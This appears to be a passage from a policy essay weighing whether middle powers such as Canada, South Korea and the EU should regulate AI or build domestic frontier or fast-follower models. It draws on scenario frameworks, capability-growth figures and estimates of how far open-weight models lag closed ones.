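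By October officials accepted that the frontier had moved, and they announced a separate project with the stated aim of competing with leading Chinese open models. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the state would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) and private companies would have to match it. Most of the state's money would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The project is due to start in March 2027 if parliament approves the budget this month. Public and private money together would come to about 1.4% of Leicht's $500 billion. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that the older project will have much purpose if the new one works, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

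| | Canada | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| General AI law | Proposed in 2022, lapsed in January 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| Enforcement | None | Mostly deferred until at least January 2027 |
| Public investment in a frontier or national developer | Up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere | 4.7 trillion won planned |
| Public support for computing | C$1 billion fund; support for 500 megawatts proposed | About 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the competition in late 2026; 10,000 newer chips planned |
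| Result by December 2026 | Investment announced, with payment in stages | One model in the world's top ten, three teams left in the competition |

The Korean conflict of interest may appear just as the national project starts to succeed. A team with 1,000 B200 chips, running at 40% of top speed for six months, would reach about a seventh of the 10²⁶ operations that trigger the Basic Act's extra safety duties, so for now those duties fall mainly on foreign developers. But 10,000 such chips would pass the threshold in about four months, and Vera Rubin chips are faster. The science ministry would then have to enforce the duties against a developer it had selected and financed. The grace period could end in January 2027, two months before the project starts, although the ministry has said it might extend the period.

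Neither Canada nor South Korea shows that governments must choose between AI rules and domestic AI companies. Canada's bill failed before the government bought into Cohere, and South Korea passed its law before it funded national models. South Korea at least has a legal basis for making demands of foreign developers, which it could make useful by raising the fines, while Canada would have to start with a new bill.

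### Would another frontier developer make AI safer?

Competition limits how long a careful developer can spend on safety tests. Suppose the leading developer will delay a model for testing only as long as it stays first. If it leads by six months, it can test for up to six months, but a new competitor two months behind would cut that to two. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models an AI race mathematically and finds that extra teams can increase the danger, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

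South Korea shows part of this process, since one developer's progress persuaded its government to finance another. Officials justified the frontier project by saying that global competition had entered a new phase after Anthropic previewed Mythos in April. Every additional developer adds to the problem, because OpenAI has the option to relax its safety requirements when a competitor is less careful. Thieves could also steal a dangerous model from the new developer.

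On the other hand, a government with no frontier developer can't offer to limit its own frontier development in a negotiation. If Washington and Beijing discussed a limit on training, Canada and Europe could ask to be heard, but neither could offer to stop a frontier training run in return. Abecassis and colleagues think a joint developer would give its members more influence over global AI governance, and that its models would give them valuable bargaining power in future negotiations. Its members could also refuse to release a model until outsiders had tested it, which would show whether a developer can do this and stay competitive.

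The Canadian business writer Don Tapscott wants middle powers to build AI together and to license and inspect the most powerful systems. He concedes in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) that middle powers can't force American or Chinese labs to stop.

Both arguments get stronger as the new developer approaches the frontier, because one that stays a year behind puts little pressure on the leaders and brings its government little influence. Since several American companies already compete closely, one more frontier developer would probably shorten the leader's margin only slightly, while middle powers would go from having none to having one. That favours building, but only if the governments stay cautious once they own a developer, which the 2023 dispute gives reason to doubt. They could bind themselves in advance by funding a developer only if it has each model independently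 tested before release and promises to pause if other developers do. Canada's published conditions for Cohere include neither requirement.

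## Under which AI futures does each route pay?

Market rules give a country the most influence when the best AI models are much better than cheap alternatives, developers still sell them abroad, and progress is slow enough for regulators to keep up. Domestic models matter most when the best foreign models are not for sale, but only a frontier model can replace those. As of December 2026, progress is fast, and on most measures the best open-weight models are three to seven months behind the best models for sale.

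### Carnegie's four worlds

Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, argues with Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil that two variables should drive a middle power's choices. One is the speed of frontier progress. The other is what they call the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the best systems are than open models and other cheap substitutes. Together they give four worlds:

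| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |

The article places Chokepoint World at fast progress and a large premium. The positions of the other three are inferred from their names.

In Chokepoint World, more compute keeps bringing large gains, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The labs also learn to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Washington then has the motive and the means to restrict the best systems. Allied government agencies might get some access, but the public would get very little. Winter-Levy and his co-authors see the June export order as an early sign of this world. They add that the two variables are linked, since gains from compute can produce both fast progress and a large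 lead. They also say the world may move from one quadrant to another.

Other writers choose different variables. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, asks how interchangeable models will become and how much capital it will take to build one. In his "Brent Crude AI" scenario, models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only giant companies can afford to produce them, so a small premium would not by itself make a domestic developer affordable. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* uses two variables, speed and whether one actor dominates. Dominance matters to a regulator because a country loses much less by banning one of several competing models than by banning the only good one.

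### What each route would achieve

The ratings in this table are inferences from each route's record and do not come from Carnegie. "Follower" means a domestic fast follower.

| World | Route | Influence over development | Access | Income | Diplomatic voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Rules | Weak | None | None | Weak |
| | Follower | None | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Tiered Access | Rules | Strong | Weak | None | Strong |
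| | Follower | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Transform or Die | Rules | Weak | Little needed | None | Moderate |
| | Follower | Weak | Little needed | Weak | Weak |
| Adopt for Advantage | Rules | Moderate | Little needed | None | Moderate |
| | Follower | Weak | Little needed | Weak | Weak |

Rules work by putting conditions on sales, so they lose most of their force in Chokepoint World, where Washington would be blocking those sales anyway. The European Commission could still pressure a developer through that developer's older products. A domestic model at the frontier would serve all four aims, so this is the world in which Leicht's $500 billion project makes sense. Winter-Levy suggests that the best option for some middle powers may instead be a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. He and his co-authors expect such positions to be useful in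 almost every future. A cheaper way to gain income alone is to invest in frontier AI companies once they go public, as the research group Forethought suggests middle powers do. A small shareholding would bring a share of the profits but no control.

Rules are strongest in Tiered Access, where developers still sell abroad but different customers get different models. A large premium lets developers charge high prices, so they lose more by leaving a market, but it also makes a ban more painful for the country that imposes it. The regulator will therefore probably win changes that cost a developer little compared with its sales, such as better testing, and have more trouble winning expensive ones. A follower could serve customers whom Washington puts in a lower tier.

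If Transform or Die means fast progress with a small premium, good models are cheap everywhere and countries that are slow to adopt them fall behind. A regulator can ban any one model with little loss to its country. But it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and a developer that gives its model away has little revenue to lose. Rules for hospitals and banks that use AI would have more effect than rules for AI developers. A domestic developer would struggle to charge for something its competitors give away. Diplomacy would involve more countries than in Chokepoint World, because one or two governments could not control the technology by themselves.

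In the Adopt for Advantage scenario, models are just as cheap, but governments and standards bodies have more time. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommends competing at fitting frontier AI into governments and economies, a strategy that suits this scenario. In a similar scenario from Gahntz, "Generic AI", Europe's lack of frontier labs stops being a liability, but European AI would still run on American cloud companies' infrastructure and foreign hardware.

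### How fast is AI improving?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, a gain of about 10 points a year. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 166 by October 2026, and that two other models were ahead of them. That is a gain of at least 16 points in 14 months, or about 14 a year. Progress seems to have sped up, but Epoch's margins of error are wide, and GPT-4's score, for example, could be anywhere from 121 to 134.

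The length of the tasks that models can do is easier to picture than a point on this index. The evaluator METR estimates how long tasks would take a person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Using METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that this length doubles every 5.5 months, or grows about 4.5-fold a year, for closed models, whose developers do not publish their parameters. At this rate, a developer whose model can handle an eight-hour task today would have one that can handle a 36-hour task a year from now. Carnegie's two categories have no agreed boundary, but this growth is fast compared with the years it takes to pass laws and build data centres.

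### How large is the frontier premium?

Most estimates measure the premium in months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the date when a proprietary model that matched its score first went on public sale. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

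Other estimates cover particular skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), both look at cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

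| What the estimate compares | Gap | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model | 93 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open model | 177 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January | 4 months | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Barry |
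| Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | August 2026 | Semafor |
| Furniture assembly | about 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Tests with public questions | 4–6 months | – | *How far behind are open models* |
| Tests with private questions | 8–10 months | – | *How far behind are open models* |

The gap is larger on private tests, and the other rows may understate it because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The second row matters to a defence ministry that refuses to use Chinese models. Its best open alternative, Amazon's Ergo, is almost twice as far behind.

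It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, finds that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he thinks a lead of about 12 months is more realistic than one of four or six.

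The value of a lead also depends on more than its length in months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. For those tasks, the premium may already be small. Leicht gives the example of a company that discovers a new material a few months before its competitors. If it takes 24 months to get a product off the production line, the head start hardly matters. It would matter more if factories could test and improve products much faster.

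Faster progress also makes each month of lag matter more. With a doubling time of 5.5 months, a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can do tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would mean tasks 4.6 times as long. An economy could therefore move from Transform or Die towards Chokepoint World even if the lag stayed at 4.4 months.

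All these estimates leave out models that developers use only in-house. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a lab holds a model for six months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, a visible gap of three months becomes a real gap of about nine. The open model's developer may also have delayed its release, which would reduce the difference. If labs stopped releasing their best models altogether, open models would catch up with the last public one, and the measured gap would fall to zero while the real gap grew.

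This problem matters to governments that want to know how far ahead their rivals are in AI research or cyberattacks. For them, the evidence suggests a situation closer to Chokepoint World than published scores do. Companies choosing which model to buy can ignore the problem, because they can't buy in-house models anyway.

### Are fast followers either too weak or unnecessary?

Leicht objects that smaller, fast-follower projects would be too weak if Washington locks away the best models and unnecessary if it doesn't. He adds that a lockdown would make following harder. He told 80,000 Hours that some followers build their models independently, spend almost as much as the leaders and still finish later. Others save money by studying and distilling the leaders' models, which they couldn't do without access to them.

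The dilemma is convincing if the lockdown is long and complete, but access can also be partly open, and AI Frontiers gives a reason to expect that. A government can lock up AI whose value is mainly military, but AI that is valuable mainly for raising economic output has to spread through the economy, and ideally to allies, before it does much good. Washington might therefore restrict models for cyberattacks while letting companies sell others abroad.

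In that case, a follower's value depends on whom a country is defending itself against. A hospital whose attackers use open-weight models needs tools about as good as theirs, and a follower could provide them. A follower would be much less help against an intelligence agency that uses a frontier model.

Suppose a country gains €100 million a day from foreign frontier models and temporarily loses access to them. Existing open-weight models would preserve 70% of that gain, and a slightly better domestic model would preserve 75%. These figures are invented and assume that everyone can switch immediately.

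| Length of cut-off | Loss without a fallback | Loss with an open-weight model | Loss with a domestic follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | €1.8 billion | €0.54 billion | €0.45 billion |
| 180 days | €18 billion | €5.4 billion | €4.5 billion |

In an 18-day cut-off, switching to open-weight models would save the country €1.26 billion, which is a good reason to prepare for the switch. A domestic follower would save only another €90 million, too little to make a good case for financing one. The case is stronger if the country won't use Chinese models. If the best remaining open model preserved only 50% of the value at risk, the follower would reduce the loss from €900 million to €450 million.

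A fallback can also save money even when nobody uses it, because it limits what a frontier developer can charge. If a customer values a frontier model at €100 and a free open one at €80, a free domestic model worth €85 would lower that limit from €20 to €15. But a model that customers use only as a bargaining tool earns nothing, so the government would have to keep paying for it. Open models already put much of this pressure on prices. Mozilla found one that scored two points below Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index at 30% of the price.

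A successful follower could also provoke the US government. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that if a follower published its models and stayed four months behind American labs, terrorists and hostile states would get each dangerous ability four months after the Americans did. American labs would also have only four months to sell each model before a cheap competitor appeared. The follower could avoid the first problem by keeping its models private, but other countries would then depend on it for access.

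### Can either route arrive in time?

The AI Act took 64 months to go from a proposal in April 2021 to enforceable rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. Leicht hopes a middle-power project could deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch. Building looks much faster partly because Leicht's two years exclude the political negotiations counted in the AI Act's 64 months.

If a coalition took as long to agree on the project as the EU took to pass the AI Act, about 38 months, the first frontier model would arrive 62 months after the proposal. Building would then take almost exactly as long as regulating did. By Leicht's rule that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion, the cost would rise from $500 billion to more than $1.1 trillion. He fears it could rise even faster, and told 80,000 Hours that by the time governments had agreed on $600 billion, the project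 might need about $1 trillion.

The EU has one advantage in the next round, because it already has a law and an office to enforce it. The Commission can ask new questions or designate another model as a systemic risk without a new law. Britain and Canada would have to start from the beginning. But a new law can take less than five years. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect 13 months after the National Assembly passed it.

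If progress stays fast, at Mozilla's rate for closed models, the length of tasks that AI can do would grow about 20-fold in two years, from eight hours to roughly a month of full-time work. A rule that lists particular tests could be out of date before it took effect. A duty to look for new risks and report them would last longer, but only if the regulator had people who could check the reports.

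Fast progress also makes it expensive to wait for certainty. In June, Leicht still preferred access deals and said he would switch to the large project if those deals failed and governments became willing to pay. By his rule, the project would cost about $600 billion if it started now and $800 billion a year later. If a year of waiting would show for certain whether the project was necessary, waiting would have the lower expected cost unless the chance that it was necessary was already above 75%. If the price rose to $1 trillion within the year, that threshold would fall to 60%.

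This calculation leaves out the harm from getting a frontier model a year later. In Chokepoint World that could matter more than the money, because the leaders would have another year to use AI to improve their own models. Winter-Levy and his co-authors advise governments to keep their options open and gather information where the right choice is unclear, but warn that countries that wait for complete clarity may be too late. Governments can take some useful measures without knowing which future will arrive. Gahntz recommends making it cheaper to switch cloud providers, requiring AI systems to work together, and attaching conditions to public AI spending. None of these would produce a frontier model, but governments could start on them while still debating whether to build one.
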